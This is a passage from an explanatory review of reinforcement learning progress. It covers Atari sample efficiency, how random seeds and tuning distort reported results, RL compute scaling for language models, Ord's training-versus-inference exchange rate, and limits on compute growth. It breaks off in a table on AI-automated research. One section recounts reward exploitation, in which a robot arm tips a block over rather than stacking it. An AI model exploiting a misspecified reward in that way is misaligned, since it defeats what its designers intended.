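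Progress was also uneven. Efficiency hardly improved in the more than a year and a half between the "dueling" network (which estimates separately how good a situation is and how much each action adds) and C51. Dorner suggests that researchers had used up the easy gains of 2015 and needed a new idea. That idea came in 2017, when researchers began to predict the whole range of possible future rewards instead of only their average, and several quick improvements followed. This looks like the succession of S-curves that Ge and colleagues propose for language models. Someone who fitted a trend in late 2016 could easily have concluded that the field had stalled.

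Part of the measured gain reflects a change in researchers' goals. Around 2019 they became more interested in learning from very little data, and they improved Rainbow's efficiency at this more than tenfold by changing its settings, mainly by updating the network more often per frame. One such version used 32 times as much computation per sample. Such tuning can produce a steep trend for a few years, but Dorner expects diminishing returns from it. His method also leaves out the samples researchers use while developing an algorithm, and DQN's published curve falls short of its reported best score, which may exaggerate later progress. He measured progress only on simulated robots because few researchers used the available tests for physical ones.

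By 2020 researchers had shifted their main focus from achieving the best median score to the hardest games, aiming to exceed 100% on all 57. DeepMind's Agent57 did so that year.

### How chance and tuning affect published scores

Every point on these curves comes from training runs that depend partly on luck. The network starts with random weights and the agent makes random moves, so two runs of the same program can end very differently. A number called the random seed determines this randomness, and researchers normally average the results of several runs with different seeds.

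Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed how misleading a small number of runs can be. They trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward by running, and changed only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the learning curves differed so much that a reader would have taken them for two algorithms, and a statistical test also found a difference (p = 0.0016). *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that no deep RL paper in Henderson and colleagues' review used more than five seeds, and some reported only the best few of a larger set of runs.

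Details that papers often treat as minor had effects just as large. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the algorithm PPO scored 2,790 with a small network and 61 with a larger one. Three published implementations of TRPO, using the same network design on HalfCheetah, scored 1,939, 834 and 205. A research group that tunes its own method carefully and runs the older method with poor settings can therefore report a large improvement even if its method is no better.

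Agarwal and colleagues measured the problem on Atari 100K, a test that allows each agent 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, on each of 26 games. They trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each, then drew small random samples of the runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The medians varied so much that a reliable one would need 50–100 runs per game, while most papers had used three to five. Some papers had also reported the highest score reached during training instead of the score at the end. This made one method, CURL, seem better than an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL.

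They warn that ignoring this uncertainty "gives a false impression of fast scientific progress". The effect is strongest for a curve of records, because a record is the maximum of many noisy results. Suppose many groups tested equally good algorithms, with normally distributed scores. The best of 10 results would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5, so the record would rise as papers accumulated even though the algorithms were no better. Such a rise soon slows down. It could explain many of the small gains from one paper to the next, but hardly the whole rise at 200 million frames, from DQN's median of less than 100% to MuZero's 731%.

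Agarwal and colleagues proposed reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs and so ignores unusually good and bad ones. Many researchers now do this. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports both, though still with five runs per game. These statistics don't remove the randomness in training. *GzDRL* (2026) introduces a robot simulator that behaves identically every time. Five training runs with the same seed produced the same learning curve, but five runs with different seeds produced widely scattered ones.

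### Irpan's objections and how they have aged

Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, argued against the enthusiasm of the time in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). He believed that deep RL could eventually work, but when people asked whether it could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time.

One of Irpan's objections, that deep RL had few practical uses, is clearly weaker now. In 2018 he could find only two, both at Google: reducing power consumption in data centres and helping to design neural networks. AI companies now routinely apply deep RL to language models after pre-training, and Irpan had hoped RL would be used as a final step in this way.

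He also complained that other methods often beat deep RL. A standard search algorithm easily outperformed DQN on Atari, although it could try out moves in the game itself before choosing one. MuZero later combined the two approaches by learning its own model of the game and searching within that model.

His objections about rewards are harder to overcome with better algorithms. An agent maximises the reward its designers wrote down, which may not be what they wanted. In one experiment, a robot arm was supposed to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to tip the block over. More often, Irpan says, the agent settles for a poor solution because it never tries a better one. One simulated HalfCheetah learned to move forward on its back and never discovered running. A more efficient algorithm may explore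 better, but it will also exploit a badly written reward sooner.

The instability Irpan described also persists, as the scattered curves in *GzDRL* show. When he trained an agent to balance a pendulum, one of the simplest tasks available, three of ten runs with identical settings failed, a rate he said counts as working.

Irpan also suspected that successful agents might be overfitting to quirks of the game they trained on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making Atari games easier. In the modified Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Trained agents play worse against this opponent because they have learned to judge the ball's position from the opponent's movements. Across 17 games, every type of agent scored lower on the modified versions, though one type, IMPALA, stayed above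 the human level on average. For comparison, 128 people practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. They adapted far better than the agents.

Agents that overfit are still skilled at the original games. *AtariBench* (2026) compares agents trained for a single game with current general-purpose models that can interpret images. The specialised agents rank first on 14 of 16 games.

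### Learning from two hours of play

Sample efficiency, the subject of Irpan's best-known complaint, has improved the most. Rainbow needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach a median of 100%, while most people learn an Atari game within minutes. The Atari 100K benchmark allows only 100,000 steps of four frames each, or 400,000 frames, and in 2023 BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster) achieved superhuman performance on it. Rainbow used 45 times as many frames in 2017, which would mean that sample efficiency doubled about every 13 months, within Dorner's range of 10 to 18.

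This estimate is probably too favourable. Atari 100K has 26 games instead of 57 and leaves out those that require advanced exploration or memory. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) adds that the test's creators chose games on which their own algorithm or Rainbow already did well.

A comparison at a fixed 10 million frames suggests slower growth after 2017. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) gives mean scores of 25% for DQN, 108% for Rainbow and 374% for DreamerV3, a 2023 algorithm that learns partly from simulated play in its own model of the game. The mean grew about fourfold from DQN to Rainbow, in less than three years, and about 3.5-fold from Rainbow to DreamerV3, in a little over five. A few games with very high scores may account for much of the change in these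 means.

More recent gains on Atari 100K have required much more computation. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, averaged the estimates of five copies of BBF's network, so that the errors of individual copies partly cancel out. The interquartile mean rose by about 14%, from 0.84 to 0.96, where 1 is the human level, and the computation rose about eightfold. To save computing time, they ran both versions with fewer updates per step than BBF needs for its best results. When they instead made a single network about five times larger, the score fell to 0.72, probably because the network overfitted the small amount of data.

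Good results with little data are also a poor predictor of which algorithm will be best with a lot of it. Korkmaz trained seven well-known algorithms in both conditions and found that the rankings differed. After 100,000 steps, the dueling network from 2016 had a median of 23%, compared with 9% for C51 and 5% for IQN, a later algorithm of the same family as C51. With 200 million frames, the algorithms in that family do better than the dueling network. They predict the whole range of future rewards rather than the average, which is more informative but takes more data to learn. Korkmaz also proves, for a simplified class of problems, that a small and less accurate model can beat a larger one when data are scarce and lose to it when they are plentiful.

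The size of the reversal depends on the summary statistic. On the mean, C51 scored 31% after 100,000 steps and the dueling network 29%.

The assumption that rankings carry over had led researchers to compare new low-data methods with the wrong older ones. The DrQ paper, for example, reported an 82% improvement over DER, a version of Rainbow tuned for small amounts of data. DrQ builds on the dueling network, but the paper did not compare the two directly. Korkmaz did, and found that DrQ was only 11% better. Against Agarwal and colleagues' rerun of DrQ, the dueling network was 15% better. A trend line based on the original comparison would therefore show a large advance where there was a small one or none.

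### Long tasks

Nearly all the efficiency gains Dorner found came from off-policy methods, which are algorithms that can use the same experience many times. The most widely used is Q-learning, the method behind DQN. In *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025), Seohong Park argues that these methods do not yet work on long tasks, no matter how much data they get.

The difficulty comes from the training target, which includes the network's own estimate for the next step. Errors in that estimate pass from step to step and accumulate over a long task. Park thinks current versions break down on problems that need more than about 100 meaningful decisions.

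Park and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to move objects, solve puzzles or find their way through mazes, with tasks lasting more than 1,000 steps. They tried to remove every other obstacle by having the algorithms learn from recorded behaviour, so that they did not have to explore, and by giving them exact information about the state of the simulation instead of images. The largest datasets had a billion samples, about 1,000 times the usual size. None of the four standard algorithms solved all the tasks, and their performance often levelled off far below the best possible. Larger networks and longer training did not fix this. Only reducing the number of steps over which errors accumulate helped throughout, for instance by counting the actual rewards over several steps before relying on an estimate, or by having one part of the system set intermediate goals for another.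 Park regards these as partial solutions because they reduce the number of steps only by a constant factor.

The experiments covered only learning from recorded data, so they don't show that an agent that gathers its own experience would get stuck in the same places. But they count against extending Dorner's trends to longer and harder tasks, because those trends describe how quickly algorithms learned tasks they could already solve.

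Language models mostly avoid this problem because companies train them with on-policy methods, which learn from fresh attempts by the current model and suffer much less from accumulating errors. But each attempt is of little use after the model has changed, and collecting enough new ones can be impractical for a robot. Park estimates that a robot would need more than several months, with a person standing by to reset it, to collect as many attempts as companies use to train a language model with RL. A language model can generate new attempts as fast as its developer can pay for the computation.

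## What additional reinforcement learning buys in language models

The benefit of additional RL depends on how a language model's performance rises with RL compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in this stage of training. Researchers outside the big AI companies had little evidence about this relationship during the first year of reasoning models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues at Meta and several universities, reported the first detailed public measurements. At about the same time, Toby Ord used OpenAI's charts to argue that the returns to RL compute are very poor.

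### One round of training

Khatri and colleagues trained models mainly on mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, the model received 48 problems and wrote 16 answers to each, or 768 in all. An answer could have about 12,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, followed by up to 2,000 tokens for the solution. A program then compared the final result with the correct one and gave a reward of +1 if they matched and −1 if they didn't.

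The training procedure compares each answer with the others to the same problem by calculating its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The procedure adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages. A limit on how much any token's probability can influence the update keeps a single round from changing the model too much. The updated model then attempts the next 48 problems.

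This works only if the answers to a problem differ in quality. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model, describes a system that reduces this waste by first sampling a few answers and dropping the problem if too many or too few are correct. This matters because most of the hardware is used to generate answers. In Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated answers and 16 updated the model.

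### An S-curve in compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out how the pass rate, the share of correct answers, depends on RL compute. They measured it every 100 rounds on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training set, and fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, and R(C) is the pass rate at that compute. R₀ is the pass rate before any RL. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A. B is the steepness of the curve.

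In the largest run, B was about 1.7. At that value, a model makes half of its possible gain by C_mid, 76% by twice that compute, 91% by four times and 97% by eight times. The three doublings add 26, 15 and 6 percentage points, and each takes twice as much additional compute as the one before.

This curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. So if a company doubled its RL compute at regular intervals, the pass rate would follow an ordinary S-curve over time.

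The main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion weights. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the first 1,500, when the pass rate rises too quickly to match the formula. The fit predicted a ceiling of 0.645. The rest of the run stayed close to the predicted curve and levelled off near 0.65. The method also worked on a larger model, where they used the first 16,000 hours to predict the pass rate up to 45,000. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the estimated ceilings varied by no more than 0.015 in either direction.

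These are good predictions, but they extend to only two to three times the compute covered by the data behind them, and the curve of the main run had already begun to bend by 50,000 hours. The predicted ceiling also depended heavily on the choice of formula. Researchers usually describe pre-training with a power law, in which the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks by the same factor with each doubling of compute. A power law fitted to the same 1,500–50,000 hours predicted a ceiling of 100%, but this fell to 74% when Khatri and colleagues started the fit at 5,000 hours. The S-curve gave 64.5% with either starting point.

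Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, were more cautious about estimating ceilings. Most of their RL runs ended before performance levelled off, so they concluded that such runs can't reliably show where the ceiling is. Instead, they fitted performance as a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which describes the middle of an S-curve well but can't show where the curve levels off.

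### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues compared many versions of the training method to see which changes raised the ceiling and which only helped the model reach it sooner. During training, one program generates answers and another updates the model, and rounding errors make them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Reducing these errors by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer produced one of the largest gains, raising the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

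Using a different formula for the updates also raised the maximum performance that training could reach. So did allowing longer answers and using more problems per round, although both slowed progress at first, so a short comparison would have made the worse choice look better in each case. Model size mattered even more. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth as much RL compute.

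Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages and how to average the updates over answers of different lengths, mostly affected training speed. Training was also faster when the GPUs that generate answers kept running during updates instead of waiting.

The distinction between ceiling and speed is less clear than this suggests. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a method they call ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. Most of these versions reached the same ceiling, within the margin of error, and differed only in speed. Several changes that had seemed to raise the ceiling on their own therefore made little difference to it once the others were in place.

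A measured ceiling is thus specific to a model, a training method and a set of problems. In Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), Nathan Lambert calls the paper the first definitive one on scaling RL, but sees its curves mainly as a tool for choosing between training methods. He notes that it does not examine how different training data would change the results. His own team found that models of this size could learn to solve most problems of this kind just by imitating worked examples of reasoning. Harder problems might produce a different curve.

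### How much of the levelling-off comes from the metric

The pass rate cannot exceed 100%, which accounts for some of the levelling-off but not all of it, since Khatri and colleagues' curve flattened near 65%. Another likely cause is that the model trained repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 problems. It learns nothing more from problems it always solves, and nothing from those on which all 16 attempts fail.

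An uncapped measure of performance can make progress easier to predict. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. They had every pair of agents play the same set of levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and used the results to calculate Elo ratings, which have no upper limit. The best rating rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in training compute. This trend correctly predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute, but the trend in average game scores did not.

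With those gains, each doubling of compute multiplied an agent's odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.5. Exponential growth in compute would therefore produce slower exponential growth in the odds. However, the agents were small networks, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting such regularities in every environment. Even in Craftax, the best network size did not rise steadily with compute.

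For language models, Microsoft AI reports log-linear improvement over thousands of RL steps, the pattern that Dario Amodei also describes. But during training Microsoft also switched to newer pre-trained models as they became available, restarted after several collapses, and raised the maximum answer length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. The improvement therefore reflects better pre-training and more inference compute as well as RL. The trend also can't continue much further on the same tests, because the finished model scored 97% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students.

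### Ord's exchange rate between training and inference

Ord estimates that RL compute has to rise 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute. He bases this on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot accuracy on AIME problems against compute on a logarithmic axis. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raises it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same improvement takes four tenfold increases in compute instead of two.

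Ord checked this against a later chart from the launch of o3, in which accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. He also found that o3, with about ten times as much RL as o1, matched o1's performance using roughly a third of the tokens, as his rule predicts. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks. That would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison adds little support.

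A difference of one or two points per tenfold increase in compute, which can come from how precisely one reads the charts, changes the estimate by about a factor of two. A rise from 33% to 66% over two tenfold increases averages 16.5 points per increase. At that rate, a 60-point climb would take about 4,300 times as much compute. The o3 chart gives 15.5 points per tenfold increase, or about 7,400 times as much compute. Ord's 10,000 is a reasonable round number for slopes like these.

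The evidence for the RL slope also comes from only two models, both from one company and tested on one contest. The inference slope has broader support, since Ord finds a similar one for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME problems and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He argues that other companies' RL can't be much more efficient than OpenAI's, because their models perform about equally well. But equal performance could also come from better pre-training or more RL.

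Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data thin and recommends treating the 10,000-fold figure cautiously. One of its objections is that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts. Ord can partly answer this, because OpenAI later released a version with relative numbers, confirming that both axes cover about a 100-fold range.

Ord also compares RL with pre-training, in what he calls an educated guess. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier studies estimated that matching such an increase takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, one such step would take a million times more RL compute. The o1 charts and the two earlier estimates are all uncertain, and those uncertainties compound in this figure.

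The exchange rate between training and inference compute matters because companies pay for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. According to Ord, RL has helped mainly by making long reasoning useful. In his comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor, RL improved accuracy somewhat for answers of the same length, but the larger gain came from using about 30 times as many tokens. If further RL brings little, progress will depend more on using more tokens, which will make each use more expensive.

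### One bit of feedback per answer

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord gives a possible reason for the poor returns. In pre-training, the model predicts a token and immediately learns which one was correct. Well-trained models can already predict most text fairly well, so each token provides only about 3 bits of new information, Ord estimates. In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the model writes an entire answer before it learns anything, and the reward provides at most one bit.

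A pass/fail reward provides a full bit of information only when the model has an even chance of success. If the model already succeeds 90% of the time, the result is more predictable and provides about half a bit on average.

In one round of Khatri and colleagues' training, the 768 results contain at most 768 bits, and the answers can total about 10.8 million tokens. At 3 bits per token, pre-training on the same amount of text would provide about 32 million bits, or 42,000 times as much. The gap grows with the length of the task. Ord guesses that AI agents may write a million tokens per attempt on the long software tasks that companies now want them to learn. At one bit per attempt, this training would provide about three million times less information per token than pre-training.

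Ord notes that these numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that the usefulness of information matters as well as its quantity. Knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of very little use. RL has noticeably improved models with a few per cent of the training compute, which could hardly have happened if improvement depended only on the number of bits. Ord's argument therefore helps explain why RL needs so much computation, but it can't be used to calculate the returns. Ord thinks RL has succeeded by teaching narrow skills in depth, and he doubts that it builds broad ability as pre-training did.

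### Why the early increases were cheap

RL could grow very quickly at first because it started as a tiny part of training compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL to train R1-Zero, one of the first reasoning models with published details. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. RL compute could therefore grow about 27-fold (1 divided by 0.0375) before it matched pre-training. The table shows how further increases would affect total training compute if pre-training stayed the same.

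| RL compute, relative to R1-Zero | RL as a share of pre-training | Total training compute, relative to R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75% | 1 |
| 10 | 37.5% | 1.3 |
| 27 | 100% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 375% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 3,750% | 37 |

The first 27-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute nearly doubles total training compute, and a second would multiply it by about 14. On a log-linear trend, each increase would add the same number of points to the score, about 21 on the AIME by Ord's reading of the OpenAI charts.

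Anyone who looked only at the scores from when RL was cheap would see rapid improvement with little increase in cost. Ord estimated in November 2025 that companies had increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply that cost by nearly a million, which is impossible for the foreseeable future.

Companies disclose little about how far they have moved through this phase. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that its RL compute had reached the level of its pre-training compute. If so, xAI could no longer scale up RL without adding substantially to its total training cost. Ord thought in November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite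 reached that point but were probably close. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from scaling RL by another 10 or 100 times, after which further gains would be expensive. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that the rapid growth in compute for reasoning training probably could not last much more than a year.

Using a larger share of compute for RL may still be worthwhile. Shen and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and RL, using small language models that learned chess first from human games and then by practising on puzzles. With a small budget, it was best to use nearly all the compute for pre-training, because RL achieved little with a weak model. As the budget grew, pre-training brought diminishing returns and the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for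 a model with 20 million weights. The shares for commercial models may be very different, but this result gives companies a reason to expand RL faster than pre-training for a while.

### What could change the exchange rate

Ord's calculation assumes that RL will remain as inefficient as it was in o1 and o3, but Epoch AI thinks it has probably become more efficient. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL when it was a small part of the training cost, and methods and practice tasks have since improved. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's pass rate rose more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek had used.

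Doubling the slope would change Ord's exchange rate so that a 60-point gain took only two tenfold increases in RL compute instead of four, and 100 times more RL would improve performance as much as 100 times more inference. Epoch AI acknowledges that the comparison used far less compute than o1 and o3, so the same improvement may not appear at their scale. Some of the gains are also hard to repeat because they came from one-time fixes, such as correcting a rounding problem.

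Better pre-training can make RL more effective too. In the chess experiments, models that had trained on more human games started RL at a higher level and improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with a billion weights, pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. The slope in Ord's charts may therefore be too low for later models with better pre-training.

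In the chess models, additional RL steadily raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt. For all but the smallest models, however, it hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and sometimes reduced it. Much of the gain was therefore in reliability on puzzles that the models could already solve occasionally. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes led a model to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

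Richer feedback could weaken Ord's information argument, because rewarding each correct step gives the model much more to learn from than a single reward at the end. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that rewards based only on the outcome take little compute but are weak, while having another model judge the intermediate steps takes additional inference compute. Richer feedback therefore improves the gain per unit of compute only if the model learns enough faster to make up for the compute spent on judging.

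Epoch AI also expects the high cost of long reasoning to be temporary. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models learn to do the same work with fewer tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but the cost fell only to about a third because each token was more expensive. At 5- to 10-fold a year, a 100-fold increase in the cost of a task would be reversed in two to three years. Epoch AI warns that the trend may look faster on benchmarks than in real use, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle. New capabilities would still be expensive at first.

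The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, without the slowdown that a simple reading of Ord's argument might suggest. This counts against the idea that gains from RL had already run out in 2025, but Ord had allowed for one or two more jumps. The index also reflects better pre-training and longer reasoning, so it doesn't measure how much of the rise came from RL. To measure that, a company would have to publish how a recent model's performance changed with RL compute when the pre-trained model and answer length were held fixed.

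## Whether compute, money and AI-assisted research can keep growing

The Epoch Capabilities Index rose steadily while AI companies were multiplying their computing power every year. Anyone who extends that trend to 2030 is assuming that computing power will keep growing at that rate, or that something else will make up for slower growth. The main candidate is better software, and much of the current dispute is about how much AI can speed up the research that produces it.

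### What slower growth in compute would do to scores

Suppose again that a score follows S = a + b·log₂ C. If compute C grows by a factor g each year, the score gains b·log₂ g points a year. Fivefold growth brings 2.32b points and twofold growth brings b points. If a company had been multiplying its compute by five each year and could then only double it, its yearly gain would fall to 43% of what it had been. Its score would still rise in a straight line, but less steeply. If compute instead rose by a fixed amount each year, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, and the score would rise more and more slowly.

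*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the ECI rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in compute would add about 10.5 points a year. The paper treats better software as equivalent to more compute and assumes that software improvements triple what each unit of compute achieves every year, which would add another 7 points a year.

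If growth in compute slowed from fivefold to twofold, the yearly gain with software included would fall from about 17.5 points to 11.5. That is a loss of a third, compared with more than half when software is excluded. The index has risen by about 14 points a year, so at least one of these estimates is probably too high.

Losing a third of the yearly growth in ECI would matter a great deal for time horizons. If the horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points, growth of 14 points a year doubles it about every 4.3 months. With a third less growth, each doubling would take about 6.5 months. Growth is exponential in both cases, but over three years the faster rate multiplies the horizon by about 340 and the slower one by less than 50.

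### How long compute and spending can keep growing

An earlier trend in compute growth did not last. In "AI and Compute" (2018), OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Six more years at that rate would have made the largest runs over two million times bigger. At the four- to fivefold annual growth that Cunningham and colleagues give for the period since 2010, they would have become 4,000 to 16,000 times bigger. Nobody could have paid for the faster growth, because a training run that cost $1 million at the start would have cost over $2 trillion six years later, or over $200 billion if chips had become ten times cheaper.

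Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, but individual models don't follow this trend closely. It concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

The supply of chips also limits how fast training compute can grow. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which cites Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, their share of that stock grows by about half each year, unless the runs also take longer, and this can continue only while the share is small.

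Companies could keep training compute growing for a while by moving compute from experiments to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. Moving compute away from experiments would, however, leave less for the research that improves the software.

Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though some, such as Anthropic, are outliers. Most of the companies' spending is still funded by outside investors, so it depends on what those investors expect of future models. If a company spent $10 billion this year and tripled its spending every year, it would be spending more than the world economy's annual output within nine years. Cheaper chips allow compute to grow faster than spending, but this only postpones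 the limit.

Electricity and building sites could become obstacles much sooner. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Over three years, developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion.

RL needs new tasks as well as chips. Ho writes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on training data, including practice environments for RL, but there are hardly any public estimates of how fast this spending has grown. New tasks are easier to get for some skills than for others. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write many mathematics problems and keep only those whose answers pass a check. This method doesn't work for tasks that no program can score, so a shortage of such tasks may limit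 RL before a shortage of compute does.

### Why estimates of software progress differ so widely

If developers need a third as much compute to reach a given level of capability as they did a year earlier, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Estimates of its growth range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. The higher figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year for all stages of training together, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Over three years, 3-fold annual growth would make compute 27 times as effective, and 60-fold annual growth would make it 216,000 times as effective.

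Part of the disagreement comes from poor data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models reach the top of most benchmarks too quickly for anyone to use the same test for long. One method is to choose a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Each line is based on a handful of models, and one line implied growth of 30,000-fold a year. Other researchers fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, which requires stronger assumptions. Ho admits that one of his papers assumed all companies had equally good software at any given time. That assumption is false, and Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than Ho's paper estimated.

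Researchers also differ in what they count as software. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks better training data explain much of the gain. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed only 3% of its training compute. Distillation lets a developer reproduce an existing capability with less compute, but the company with the best model has no better one to learn from.

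Some improvements also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. To reach the same result, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, roughly the size of recent large runs in the paper's data, the total gain from algorithmic improvements exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so this estimate assumes the trend continues over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute.

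If Gundlach and colleagues are right, software's contribution to growth depends partly on compute. An improvement that helps mainly at large scale raises measured efficiency only as long as companies keep increasing the size of their training runs. Slower growth in compute would then also reduce the 7 ECI points a year credited to software, and the total loss would be more than a third.

### When AI that improves AI would accelerate

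AI progress could still continue through better software if AI took over the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI systems could do every part of AI research while the hardware stayed the same. Better software would make the AI researchers more capable or more numerous, and they would improve the software further. But researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so further ones get harder to find.

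Economists have a standard model for this. Let A be the efficiency of the software and R the research effort. The growth rate of A is

(dA/dt)/A = k·R^λ·A^(−β)

Here k is a constant, λ describes how much additional effort speeds up research, and β how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It falls as the software improves if λ is smaller than β, stays constant if they are equal, and rises if λ is larger. Growth therefore accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β, called the return to research, is above 1. When effort grows steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort.

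In all three cases in the table, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and λ is 1, which means that doubling the effort halves the time needed for the same work.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | r | Months taken by the first four doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 0.63 | 6, 9, 13.5, 20 | Fades |
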